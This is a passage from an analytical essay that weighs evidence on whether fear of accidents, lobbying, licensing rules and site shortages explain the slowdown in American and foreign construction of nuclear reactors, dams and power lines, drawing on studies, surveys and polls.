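New safety rules had a longer effect on plants already under construction. The fastest construction times stayed at about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, rose sharply for those begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. Koomey and Hultman suggest that the plants from 1973 and 1974 were just far enough along in 1979 for new rules to require expensive changes, while builders could alter later plants more easily. But utilities with too much capacity also slowed construction on purpose, and nobody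 has separated the two causes state by state.

Three Mile Island had no clear effect on reactor building in the rest of the world. Using construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, Csereklyei found a worldwide effect so close to zero that it could easily be chance. That fits with fear being confined to the United States, but it also means the fall in starts elsewhere in the late 1970s needs another explanation.

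### Chernobyl and the count of operating reactors

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), is the best-known attempt to measure the accident's effect on nuclear construction. They studied the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant and measured the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors. They classed 15 of the countries as democracies, based on their political systems in 1985.

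| Change in yearly reactor growth after Chernobyl | Democracies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| No further controls | −0.70 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Adjusted for income per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Adjusted for each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

On the last measure, the average democracy added about one fewer reactor a year after 1986 than its earlier trend implied. The gap between democracies and other countries looks large partly because democracies started with more reactors, 294 of the world's 363 in 1985. The fall in democracies was 3.3 times their average growth over the whole period, compared with 2.3 times for other countries.

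The main weakness is using the number of operating reactors as the outcome, because that number reflects decisions made long before. According to Koomey and Hultman, utilities eventually canceled every American reactor ordered after 1973. The 30 reactors that received full licenses between 1985 and 1990 had therefore been ordered at least 12 years earlier. Because orders collapsed in 1975, the supply of new reactors was bound to run out 12 years later, even without the Chernobyl accident.

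In their draft, Makarin and colleagues extrapolate from the earlier trend and calculate that the United States lost 173 reactors after Chernobyl. At the end of 1985, American utilities had only 35 reactors on order or under construction. The NRC licensed 23 of these, utilities canceled nine, and three were still unfinished in 2003. So at most 12 of the 173 could have been existing projects. The rest would have required new orders, and utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978.

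*The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post about the draft on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that Chernobyl ended American nuclear construction and that Three Mile Island had very little effect. The post confuses when reactors opened with when utilities stopped wanting them. The number of operable American reactors even rose after Chernobyl, from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990.

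Construction delays could partly explain the result. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. If opponents held up half-finished plants, openings could fall soon after an accident. But the outcome measure also subtracts reactors that close, so retirements of old plants would look like a drop in new ones.

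The draft also doesn't compare reactors with other large plants. It uses regressions to compare each country's reactor growth before and after 1986, and attributes the difference to Chernobyl. The same method would wrongly blame Chernobyl for the end of large hydropower additions in the United States, which also came in the mid-1980s. A better test would check whether reactor building declined more than dam and coal plant building in the same countries.

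Csereklyei's data suit the question better because they record construction starts. After adjusting for energy use and each country's starts in the previous year, Csereklyei found that starts worldwide began to weaken in 1976 or 1977 and stayed below average from 1986 on. Taken literally, the estimates mean that Chernobyl was associated with a 56 percent fall in the capacity started each year, or 42 percent after allowing for a steady downward trend (falls of 0.82 and 0.54 in the logarithm of capacity).

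Those percentages are unreliable. Countries started no reactors in more than half of the observations, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure to take logarithms. Csereklyei also ran 30,504 regressions for each country to decide how long each accident's effect lasted and kept the one that fitted best, which makes the final result look more certain than it is. The data leave out American plants abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island, so starts in the 1970s look lower than they were.

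Some of the national results also have simpler explanations. France already got 65 to 70 percent of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s and sometimes had to run them below capacity, so it had little need for more. Belgium and Germany also built less through 2009, while Japan showed no negative effect. The length of the slowdown was not visibly related to a country's distance from Chernobyl. The accident probably reduced construction in parts of Europe, but these studies can't establish by how much.

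### Fossil-fuel companies and mining unions

Makarin and colleagues provide better evidence about who used the fear. Coal companies, miners' unions and railroads lobbied together against nuclear subsidies in the 1960s, but they did not prevent the boom in reactor orders. If the Chernobyl accident made politicians more receptive, the same lobbying should have worked better after 1986.

One study matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were less likely to cast anti-nuclear votes. Afterward they were more likely to, and the change was larger for close votes and for the 37 bills that directly affected nuclear development. Newspapers that had relied more on fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident, although the companies did not significantly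 increase their advertising.

Donations from fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other companies in the 1986 election cycle, and stayed about 49 percent higher over the next decade. Both estimates are only marginally significant. The election cycle began more than a year before the Chernobyl accident, and oil prices crashed at about the same time as the accident, which gave oil companies other reasons to seek help from Congress. The increase in donations can't have caused the collapse in American reactor orders, which happened 11 years earlier.

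The British evidence is more convincing because mining unions openly sponsored particular Labour members of Parliament. Coal miners had just lost a long strike, and the government saw nuclear power as a way to depend on them less. Before Chernobyl, members sponsored by mining unions made about as many anti-nuclear speeches as other members. Afterward, their speeches increased by about 1.5 a year more than those of other members. The average member made only about one anti-nuclear speech every four years.

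These members did not start talking more about hospitals, health or clean air, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change. The increase began in 1987, as an election approached, rather than in the months when the public was most alarmed. This timing suggests the unions' allies chose when to use the accident. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so the speeches don't show that the campaign stopped any reactors.

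In a January 2025 abstract of a later version, published in the program for the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), Makarin and colleagues name both public fear and fossil-fuel lobbying as important causes. They add evidence from the Soviet Union and China, and report that democracies had more news coverage of the disaster. Fear and lobbying probably amplified each other's effects, as fear and veto points did in the earlier example. The coal lobby had achieved little in the 1960s, when few people were afraid, and fear would have faded faster if nobody had benefited from prolonging it.

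### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami knocked out the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Builders worldwide started building 15 reactors in 2010, ten in 2013, eight in 2015 and three in 2016, according to figures from the annual *World Nuclear Industry Status Report* in Dawn (2017).

Most of that decline happened in China, where starts fell from ten in 2010 to two in 2016. Starts in the rest of the world fell from five to one. China froze all new projects after the Fukushima accident, according to UNIDIR (2012), the United Nations institute for disarmament research. Its engineers and state companies were as capable as before, so the freeze is good evidence that an accident can interrupt construction even where building capacity is strong. China later resumed building, and the low point in 2016 came five years after the accident,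 so Fukushima is a less likely explanation for that low than for the freeze.

The International Energy Agency blamed the worldwide decline on Fukushima, an economic crisis that had reduced demand for electricity, and a financial crisis that made expensive projects harder to finance, according to Gulf Business' *Global nuclear power sector rebounds as Fukushima horrors fade*. Both crises would have hurt dams and coal plants too, so a comparison with other large projects would again help.

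The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that safety requirements rose almost everywhere, while governments' responses ranged from phasing out nuclear power to expanding it. Germany sped up its exit, and Japan shut down its reactors. But according to the World Energy Council's *Where are we now and where are we going after Fukushima?*, most countries did not reconsider nuclear power at all, and builders did not cancel the plants already under construction. By Power Magazine's count, China, Russia, India and South Korea were building 47 of the 64 reactors under construction worldwide at the end of 2011.

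Fukushima had a clearer effect on old reactors than on new ones. Between 2011 and 2020, operators closed 65 reactors or did not extend their operating lives, removing 48 gigawatts of capacity, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Some would have closed anyway because of age or cost. In much of the West, there was little construction for the accident to stop because utilities had started few reactors in the previous 20 years.

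In a 2012 study summarized by Csereklyei, Fuhrmann predicted that countries with nuclear industries would keep building but that newcomers would become much rarer. Csereklyei also found that countries that had recently started reactors were more likely to start others. A country with trained workers and suppliers loses more by stopping, so building capacity may also affect how long a frightened government keeps its projects on hold.

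### Dams that failed

Dam disasters have killed far more people than reactor accidents. In 1963 a landslide fell into the reservoir behind Italy's Vajont dam and sent a wave over the top that killed about 2,000 people. In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in central China. Estimates of the death toll range from about 26,000 to more than 200,000, with the higher figures including famine and disease. In 1976 the Teton dam in Idaho burst while its reservoir was filling for the first time, and 11 people died.

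None of these disasters turned the world against dams. In the late 1970s, after all three, builders were completing about 1,500 large dams a year, by one of the counts given earlier. China later built the Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station.

Banqiao is weak evidence that people fear dams less than reactors, because the Chinese government kept the disaster secret for years. Secrecy has weakened the reaction to nuclear accidents too. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet military site near Kyshtym. The accident ranks above Three Mile Island on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but it received little coverage in the Soviet Union or the West, and reactor building boomed in the 1960s.

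Secrecy and distance can't explain the different reactions to the Teton Dam failure and Three Mile Island. Both happened in the United States, three years apart, and reporters covered both. Teton killed people and wrecked towns, while Three Mile Island did neither, but only the reactor accident became a lasting symbol of its technology. The effect on construction is less clear. American dam building also slowed in the decade after Teton, but the best sites already had dams, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show that the disaster caused the slowdown.

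Some of the extra fear of reactors may be reasonable. A dam threatens the valley below it, so people elsewhere know they are safe. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and people couldn't see whether it had landed on their food. Reactors of the same type can also share a fault. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island had failed in the same way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and the warning never reached the other operators. But Western countries did not use the Chernobyl design, so that accident revealed much less about their reactors.

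Italy offers the most direct comparison between reactions to dam and nuclear disasters. It kept its other dams running after the Vajont dam disaster killed about 2,000 people there, but closed all four of its reactors after Chernobyl, following a referendum. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because Italians knew about both disasters, and distance should have weakened their reaction to Chernobyl. The comparison supports the idea that people dread nuclear power in particular, although Italy relied heavily on its dams and could replace four reactors much more easily.

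## Surveys and experiments on fear of nuclear power

Italy kept its dams after Vajont and closed its reactors after Chernobyl, but a government's response to a disaster is only indirect evidence of public fear. Psychologists began measuring that fear directly in the 1970s by asking people how risky they thought various technologies were, and why.

### How people rate hazards

For *Rating the Risks*, psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked three groups of laypeople and a group of experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The third lay group, members of the Active Club, ranked it eighth. The experts considered it much less risky than the laypeople did.

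The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with technical estimates of how many people each item killed in a year, compared with only 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. For nuclear power, the possibility of a disaster seemed to explain much or all of the gap between perceived risk and expected deaths. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The federal safety study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

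That comparison makes the public look more mistaken than it was. The figure of 3,300 covers only prompt deaths, not deaths from cancers that would appear years later. A review committee also concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty, as the three psychologists noted in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

Disasters played little part in most of the other hazards, so the psychologists looked for what else made something seem risky. They had people rate each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people choose the risk, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed and scientists understand it, whether care can prevent it, how new it is, whether it kills many at once, whether it is usually fatal, and whether it causes gut-level dread. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the psychologists used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions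 and found two. One was dread, which combined the gut reaction with the ratings for killing many at once and being usually fatal. The other was unfamiliarity, which covered how new, delayed and poorly understood a risk is.

Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. Radiation alone can't explain this, because people were calm about medical X-rays and often underestimated their risks. Slovic and colleagues thought the association with nuclear weapons might account for the difference.

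The list had no separate entry for dams or power lines. Its closest items were large construction and electric power. Both scored far below nuclear power when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with Americans recruited online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

| Item | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 26 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 58 |
| Large construction | 38 | 55 |
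| Electric power | 33 | 86 |
| X-rays | 20 | 44 |

The order of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years, and dread influenced the ratings more than before. But the original participants had seen very little benefit in nuclear power, while the 2013 participants ranked it ninth of the 30 items for benefit. The 2013 participants also wanted nuclear power to be about 2.5 times safer, which is close to the 1.5 to 2.7 times they wanted for large construction. These safety answers are erratic, though, since the same people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer.

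Slovic later placed 81 hazards on the same two dimensions. Reactor accidents were near the extreme on both. People dreaded large dams but found them familiar. Electric fields were unfamiliar but not especially dreaded.

The original study had only 76 participants, and the 2013 replication had 83. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) found the same two factors in the average ratings of 382 people, but only modest support for them in individual answers. People who thought a technology was risky also tended to think it had few benefits, so some of what looks like dread may be a general dislike that makes every rating less favorable.

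### Choosing power sources without their names

A rating also doesn't measure how much nuclear power people would give up because of dread. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues estimated this in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), using an experiment on 1,226 Americans. Each participant used sliders to design the country's electricity supply for 2050 from six sources: wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, coal, and coal with carbon capture. The mix had to meet all demand and halve the power sector's emissions.

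Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the names of the energy sources. The others saw only labels such as "Technology 1", according to Grist. Dove and Clark explain in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, a university news release, that both groups got the same figures on the harm each source causes, including the number of deaths in its worst accident. These figures therefore can't explain a difference between the groups, even though a sensible person might avoid reactors because a rare accident could be terrible.

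Participants who didn't know which source was nuclear gave it about 26 percent of the supply, and those who knew gave it about 19 percent. Abdulla and colleagues equate the exact difference, 6.6 percentage points, to about 40 large reactors.

They also write that dread led people to choose 40 percent less nuclear power. That doesn't match the shares, because a fall from 26 to 19 percent is a fall of about a quarter. The 40 percent appears to be relative to the existing reactor fleet, which is how Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports it. Grist suggested that a planner who wanted 100 new reactors should expect the public to accept 60. Based on the experiment's shares, the number would be about 75.

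This experiment isolates dread more cleanly than any other evidence because it randomly assigned who saw the names. Surveys compare people who differ in many ways, and comparisons between countries are worse. But the names may have reminded participants of nuclear waste, weapons or stories about huge overruns, so the 6.6 points may include more than fear of accidents. The researchers also hid all six names at once, and the shares had to add up to 100 percent, so some participants may have chosen less nuclear power because they liked the word "solar". An experiment that hid only the word "nuclear" would separate the effect of that word from the effect of the other names.

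The experiment was also very different from a real decision about where to put a reactor, because nobody in it had to live near one, pay for it or vote on it. It also gave ordinary participants the same influence as committed opponents, who in reality might have more because they might sue.

People who saw the word "nuclear" still gave it about as large a share as it had at the time, but government forecasters expected that share to fall to 12 percent by 2050, according to Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019). Dread lowered the preferred share by about seven points, and the forecast was another seven points lower. Axios blamed the high cost of new reactors and competition from cheap gas and renewables. Past fear may have contributed to that cost, but the participants' own fear explains only the first seven points.

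### Support without construction

Polls track opinion over a longer period. The table lists some results alongside the number of commercial reactors that American utilities began building. The pollsters asked different questions, so only figures from the same pollster are comparable.

| Year | Public opinion | Reactors begun since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | About half favor nuclear power (Bisconti) | None since 1978 |
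| 1998 | 47% would definitely build more plants (Bisconti) | None |
| 2010 | 62% favor nuclear power (Gallup) | None |
| 2020 | 43% favor more plants (Pew) | Four, all in 2013; owners later abandoned two |
| 2025 | 61% favor nuclear power (Gallup); 59% favor more plants (Pew) | None |

The 2025 figures come from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) has the most favorable result, with 77 percent in favor and 71 percent who would definitely build more plants. Its percentages for and against add up to 100, so people without an opinion apparently had to pick a side. The report also gives advice on winning over the undecided. According to the National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023),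 the industry's own polls have nearly always found more support than opposition, while independent polls have tended to settle near an even split a few years after each accident.

Support has grown since 2020 on every measure, but reactors take years to plan and license, so the lack of construction starts by 2025 is weak evidence about the effect of that growth. The earlier decades are better evidence. Polls in the mid-1970s, when orders collapsed, found the public supportive or ambivalent. About half the public favored nuclear power in 1983, and utilities then went 30 years without starting a reactor. If majority opinion were the only thing holding back construction, they should have started at least some in those years. Fear among the general public today therefore can't be the only obstacle.

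Supporters of the fear explanation have two good replies. One is that rules stay in force after the fear that led to them has faded. The NRC did not propose dropping its ALARA rule until 2026, 16 years after Gallup's record, and each reactor has to meet all the requirements that have accumulated since the 1970s. A current poll can't measure what those requirements cost. But this reply depends on evidence that fear produced the rules, and many of them were responses to fires and design errors.

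The other reply is that a determined minority can stop a project that most people support. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that a sizable opposition movement had caused costly delays before Three Mile Island, when polls did not show especially strong opposition. Bisconti found that 5 percent of Americans now strongly oppose nuclear energy, compared with 30 percent who strongly favor it. A lawsuit needs only one eligible plaintiff, and at 5 percent, a county with 20,000 adults would still have 1,000 strong opponents.

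Opposition is also much stronger when the question is about a plant nearby. In March 2026, 53 percent of Americans opposed building a reactor in their area and 45 percent were in favor, according to Gallup (2026). Of all respondents, 34 percent were strongly opposed and 18 percent strongly in favor. Opposition to a local reactor was higher in 2001, at 63 percent. Even more Americans, seven in ten, opposed a local AI data center in the 2026 findings. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46 percent wanted more emphasis on nuclear power nationally, and that 71 percent of that group would accept a plant in their area. So only about a third of Americans both want more emphasis on nuclear power and would accept a plant nearby.

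Bisconti objects that "your area" may mean the middle of a city, where people would refuse any large industrial plant. 70 percent found it acceptable to add a small reactor next to the nearest existing nuclear plant. In 2022, 78 percent of people living near a plant said they would accept another reactor there. Some of them presumably work at the plant or know someone who does, and people who were very afraid may have moved away.

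Utilities can avoid much of the local opposition by building at existing sites. Both projects begun in 2013, Vogtle and V.C. Summer, were at existing nuclear plants. Vogtle cost several times as much as its Chinese counterpart and the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it, which suggests that local fear was not the main obstacle for either project.

Most people's opinions also seem easy to change. In 2025, Bisconti showed respondents a graph of how much of the time different kinds of power plant run, and strong support for nuclear power rose from 29 to 44 percent within the same survey. A year later, eight statements in favor of nuclear power, half of them about safety, raised strong support by only three points. Bisconti suspects that the safety messages reminded people of danger. Slovic and colleagues predicted this effect in 1980, arguing that an engineer who lists all the unlikely ways that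 buried waste could leak may leave the audience more worried than before. But the two surveys also differed in format, so comparing them provides only weak evidence for this explanation.

### Dams, power lines and magnetic fields

Pollsters ask about dams much less often. Gallup's list of six energy sources leaves out hydropower, which is a weak sign that dams are not a national controversy. The National Academies' list of reasons for opposing reactors helps explain why. Cancer, nuclear waste, terrorism and the link to weapons are specific to nuclear power. Noise, pollution, spoiled views, damage to a community and a lack of consultation also apply to other infrastructure, including transmission lines, so people can strongly oppose a dam or a power line without fearing it.

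Experts weren't especially worried about dams either, though perhaps they should have been. *Facts vs. Fears* reports that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers usually didn't calculate the odds of failure. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. Reactor designers, meanwhile, were arguing over accident odds of millions to one. This difference in scrutiny is consistent with people dreading reactors in particular, but a reactor accident can also spread harm much farther than a dam failure.

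Power lines also caused a health scare. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that Denver children who died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near high-current wiring. The magnetic fields around power lines had several traits that make a risk frightening. They are invisible and hard to avoid, and the feared result was leukemia in children. Press coverage spread the worry in the late 1980s, and residents began to cite it when opposing proposed lines.

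In 1996, a National Research Council committee reviewed more than 500 studies and concluded that they did not show that electromagnetic fields from power lines endangered health. Some doubt remained because some studies kept finding a weak association with childhood leukemia. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the fields as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2002.

California's response gives an idea of what the scare cost. In 1993 the state's utility regulator told power companies to reduce the fields around new lines, with a spending benchmark of about 4 percent of each project's budget. The regulator reaffirmed the policy in 2006, ten years after the committee's report, so a rule adopted out of fear can persist for power lines too. But 4 percent is tiny compared with the increases in reactor costs, and it doesn't include any delays caused by frightened neighbors. The scare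 also began too late to explain why grid construction slowed in the 1970s, and it had largely faded by the time construction of long, high-capacity lines fell after 2013.

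## Licensing and court records for dams and power lines

Few people dread dams or power lines, so their licensing files and lawsuits give an idea of how far an industry can stall without much fear. One of the first big environmental lawsuits in the United States was over a hydropower project. In 1963 Con Edison, New York City's electric utility, applied to build a plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. The plant would pump water uphill when electricity was cheap and release it through turbines when electricity was expensive. Opponents said it would scar the mountain and kill striped bass. In 1965 a federal appeals court ruled that they could sue without a financial stake, and that the government had to consider scenery and fish. Con Edison gave up the project in 1980.

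The ruling came six years before the Calvert Cliffs decision on reactors, so opponents of nuclear power took up a method that people had already used against a plant they thought would be ugly.

### Getting a license for a dam

Most non-federal hydropower builders need a license from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). According to the River Management Society's *Hydropower Licensing 101*, a license lasts 30 to 50 years, and then the owner must renew or surrender it. An applicant for a new plant usually goes through these steps.

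| Step | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary permit (optional) | FERC | Lasts up to 4 years, with a possible extension |
| Studies of fish, water and recreation | FERC approves the plan | 1 to 2 years |
| Water certification | The state | Up to 1 year |
| Conditions for public land and fish | Land and fish agencies | Several months |
| License | FERC | No binding deadline for most projects |

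A preliminary permit gives a developer first claim on a site but no right to build there. The developer then publishes an outline of the project, and agencies, tribes and residents can ask for studies. Biologists can count migrating fish only during the migration, so missing one spring can cause a year's delay.

State and federal agencies can then impose terms that FERC has little power to change. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, FERC can't license a project if the state refuses to certify that it will meet the state's water standards. States have a year to decide, but for decades applicants and states got around the limit by having the applicant withdraw the request and file it again, until a federal court restricted the practice in 2019. Agencies that manage federal land can set conditions for projects on it, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that FERC must include those conditions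 even if it disagrees with them. Fish agencies can also order the builder to install fish ladders.

License conditions can determine whether a dam stays in place. On the Klamath River in Oregon and California, federal agencies required ways for fish to get past four old dams. The owner concluded that removing the dams would cost its customers less than renewing the license, and crews removed the last of them in 2024.

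*An Examination of the Hydropower Licensing and Federal Authorization Process* (Levine, Pracheil and colleagues, 2021), a study by two national laboratories, found that a new license took about five years on average and a renewal about seven and a half. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took four years, from 2008 to 2012, to review the application for the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the hydropower figure includes studies done before the application. Still, approvals for new hydropower projects take about as long, even though most of the projects are tiny next to a reactor. The averages also leave out developers who gave up. Slow renewals do less damage than slow new licenses, because an existing plant can keep running on yearly licenses in the meantime.

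Troutman Energy Report's *Department of Energy Issues Report on Hydropower Permitting* (2021) notes that the requirements that add time and cost also protect water quality and wildlife. Orders to install fish ladders apply only to hydropower, much as the nuclear commission's rules apply only to reactors, yet few people dread harm to salmon as they dread radiation. An industry can evidently acquire its own strict rules without frightening people, so reactor-only rules are weaker evidence of dread than they first appear.

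### Why dam building stopped

Federal agencies built many of the largest American dams and did not need a FERC license, so slow licensing can't explain why the country stopped building them. The agencies needed money from Congress, and in the 1970s politicians began to turn against the spending. President Carter tried to cancel more than a dozen water projects in 1977, and a 1986 law made local beneficiaries of federal water projects pay a larger share of the cost.

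By then the agencies had also used most of the best sites. A good site for a large dam has a big river, a steep drop and a narrow canyon with solid rock, and few places have all three. In 2014 Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that dams on undeveloped stretches of American rivers could technically supply about 85 gigawatts, roughly as much as the country's existing conventional hydropower. But much of that potential is on flatter stretches, where each dam would produce little power.

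River-protection laws ruled out some of the rest. The Wild and Scenic Rivers Act of 1968 bars FERC from licensing dams on the rivers it covers, which make up less than 0.5 percent of the nation's river miles. The Act, national parks and wilderness areas together ruled out about 19 of Oak Ridge's 85 gigawatts, or 23 percent. That share probably understates the effect on large dams, because opponents concentrated on spectacular canyons, which are also the best dam sites. Congress gave up a proposed dam at Echo Park in Colorado in 1956 and two in the Grand Canyon in 1968.

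About 65 gigawatts remained outside the protected areas. In its main growth scenario in 2016, the Energy Department expected builders to use less than 2 gigawatts of that by 2050, even with better technology and cheap loans. The scenario also excluded rivers with sensitive wildlife, so cost was not the only reason for the low figure.

Some developers have a license and still don't build. A law President Trump signed in May 2026 gives certain license holders more time to start construction and could help more than three dozen projects in 15 states, according to Acharya (2026) in *Trump signs hydropower licensing bill*. Owners with licenses issued before March 13, 2020, can ask for up to six more years, the American Public Power Association explains. These projects already had licenses, so the remaining obstacle was probably money, equipment or a buyer for the power.

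It is also unclear how many of the dams that were never built would have been worth building. The 2014 study of 245 large dams by Ansar and colleagues found that planners typically expected benefits about 1.4 times as large as costs. At that ratio, a 40 percent cost overrun eliminates the expected gain, and nearly half of the dams overran by at least that much. The dams also took more than eight years to build on average, which delayed any income for their owners. Defenders of hydropower reply that a dam can run for a century and that its value for irrigation and flood control is easy to underestimate. That may justify some of the projects, but it is hard to see why a country should regret not building a dam whose benefits would barely have covered its costs.

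For large dams, the shortage of good sites probably mattered most, and protection ruled out some of the best remaining ones. Slow licensing matters mainly for the small projects that developers propose now.

### Dams in Canada, China and Norway

Canada still had excellent dam sites in the 1980s, and public utilities that wanted to use them, but opponents and regulators could hold up a dam. In 1983 British Columbia's utility regulator advised against Site C, a large dam on the Peace River, because the province did not yet need the power. The government approved it in 2014 at an estimated C$8.8 billion. Farmers and First Nations fought it, but the last turbine started in 2025, by which time the cost had risen to about C$16 billion. That 82 percent overrun is well past the point at which the typical dam in Ansar and colleagues' study stops paying for itself. British Columbia had enough building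 capacity to finish the dam, though refusing it earlier might have saved the province money.

China builds dams faster than any other country. Main construction of its 16-gigawatt Baihetan dam began in 2017, and the dam was fully operational in 2022. In 2025 China began an even larger project on the Yarlung Tsangpo River in Tibet. State companies build the dams, and residents have little power to refuse. The Three Gorges Dam displaced more than a million people. But even this authoritarian government, with plenty of engineers, suspended a plan for 13 dams on the Nu River in 2004 after scientists and environmental groups objected.

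Norway gets about nine-tenths of its electricity from hydropower and has deliberately limited how much more it builds. Since 1973 its parliament has adopted a series of plans that protect nearly 400 rivers and lakes from most hydropower development. Dams there could generate about 50 terawatt-hours a year, more than a third of what Norwegian hydropower produces now. Opposition to dams helped bring about these limits. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Sami, an Indigenous people, and their allies blockaded construction of a dam on the Alta River. The state sent hundreds of police officers and finished the dam, but afterward politicians were much more reluctant to start others.

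Norway still knows how to build. In 2000 it opened the world's longest road tunnel, 24.5 kilometers through solid rock, for a little over $100 million. A tunnel under mountains is much simpler than a subway under a city, but a country that can build one this cheaply could dam more rivers if it chose to. Norway and the United States have both stopped building dams, Norway largely by preference and the United States partly so.

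### Consent from every state

Suitable routes for long power lines still exist, and many of the lines would pay for themselves, but getting permission to build them is difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026) explains that states hold most of the power to approve a route and authorize construction. A line that crosses three states may need approval from all three, and sometimes from counties or tribes. The developer also has to buy land rights from hundreds of landowners, and usually needs a state's approval before it can force a sale.

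Each additional state that must approve a power line lowers the line's chance of full approval. If each state has an 80 percent chance of approving it, and the decisions are independent, a line through three states has a 51 percent chance of full approval and a line through six has a 26 percent chance. A single state can also delay a project for years without stopping it. Missouri regulators rejected the Grain Belt Express, a line to carry Kansas wind power east, in 2015 and again in 2017, before approving it in 2019.

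A state that lies between a power line's two ends often has good reason to refuse it. Suppose a $1 billion line is worth $900 million to the state that gets cheaper power and $400 million to the state with the wind farms, but does $20 million of harm to views and farmland in the state between them. The total benefit exceeds the cost and the harm by $280 million, but the middle state only loses. Paying that state $50 million would leave all three better off, if they could agree on who should pay.

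The parties to a new transmission line often can't agree on how to split its cost. Since 2011 FERC has required planners to divide costs roughly in proportion to benefits, and not to charge customers who get none. Planners usually count benefits that are easy to measure, such as cheaper electricity. Supporters of new lines also want to count protection against blackouts, which is harder to measure, while opponents worry that customers will pay for benefits they never receive. Grid Strategies' *2025 Transmission Planning and Development Report Card* gave planning between regions an average grade of about C-minus.

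In 2005 Congress tried to keep states from blocking power lines. It let the Energy Department designate corridors where the grid was congested, and let FERC approve lines in them if a state had "withheld approval for more than one year". In 2009 an appeals court ruled that rejecting a line did not count as withholding approval, so FERC could step in only when a state failed to answer. Two years later another appeals court threw out the first two corridors because the department had not consulted the states properly. Congress rewrote the law in 2021, but as of April 2026 the department had designated no corridors under the new version, and FERC had never used its authority to approve a line.

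Interstate gas pipelines are easier to get approved than power lines. FERC approves the route, and since 1947 that approval has allowed the company to force landowners to sell. The company doesn't need a separate siting approval from each state on the route, though states keep some power. New York blocked a major pipeline in 2016 by refusing it a water certificate. If fear explained the difference, pipelines would be harder to approve, since a gas pipeline can explode and a high-voltage line rarely hurts anyone who isn't working on it. The difference goes back to the 1930s, when Congress wrote the main laws for both industries. Gas already traveled long distances from the fields to the cities, while most electricity came from a power station nearby.

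According to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, builders finished 888 miles of high-voltage line in 2024, about half the yearly average of the early 2010s, and 554 of those miles were at 500 kilovolts. A few projects make a big difference to such totals. *Transmission Line Construction Too Slow to Meet Future Demand* (Cuthrell, 2025) mentions the roughly 125-mile Ten West Link between California and Arizona. SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, is about 550 miles long, equal to more than 60 percent of the 2024 total. Its developers applied to cross federal land in 2008 and got their final federal approval in 2023.

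Failing to build a power line does not always do harm. In 2024 the organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid studied how much more power U.S. regions should be able to exchange in extreme weather. It recommended 35 gigawatts of additional capacity, including 14 between Texas and its neighbors, but none for 13 of the 23 regions. The study did not count savings from cheaper power, which are the main reason to build many of the lines.

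### A line through Maine

In January 2018, Massachusetts chose a power line through New Hampshire to deliver the hydropower it wanted to buy from Quebec. New Hampshire's siting committee unanimously rejected the line a week later. Massachusetts then turned to a 145-mile line through Maine. The developer of that line had applied to Maine's utility commission in September 2017.

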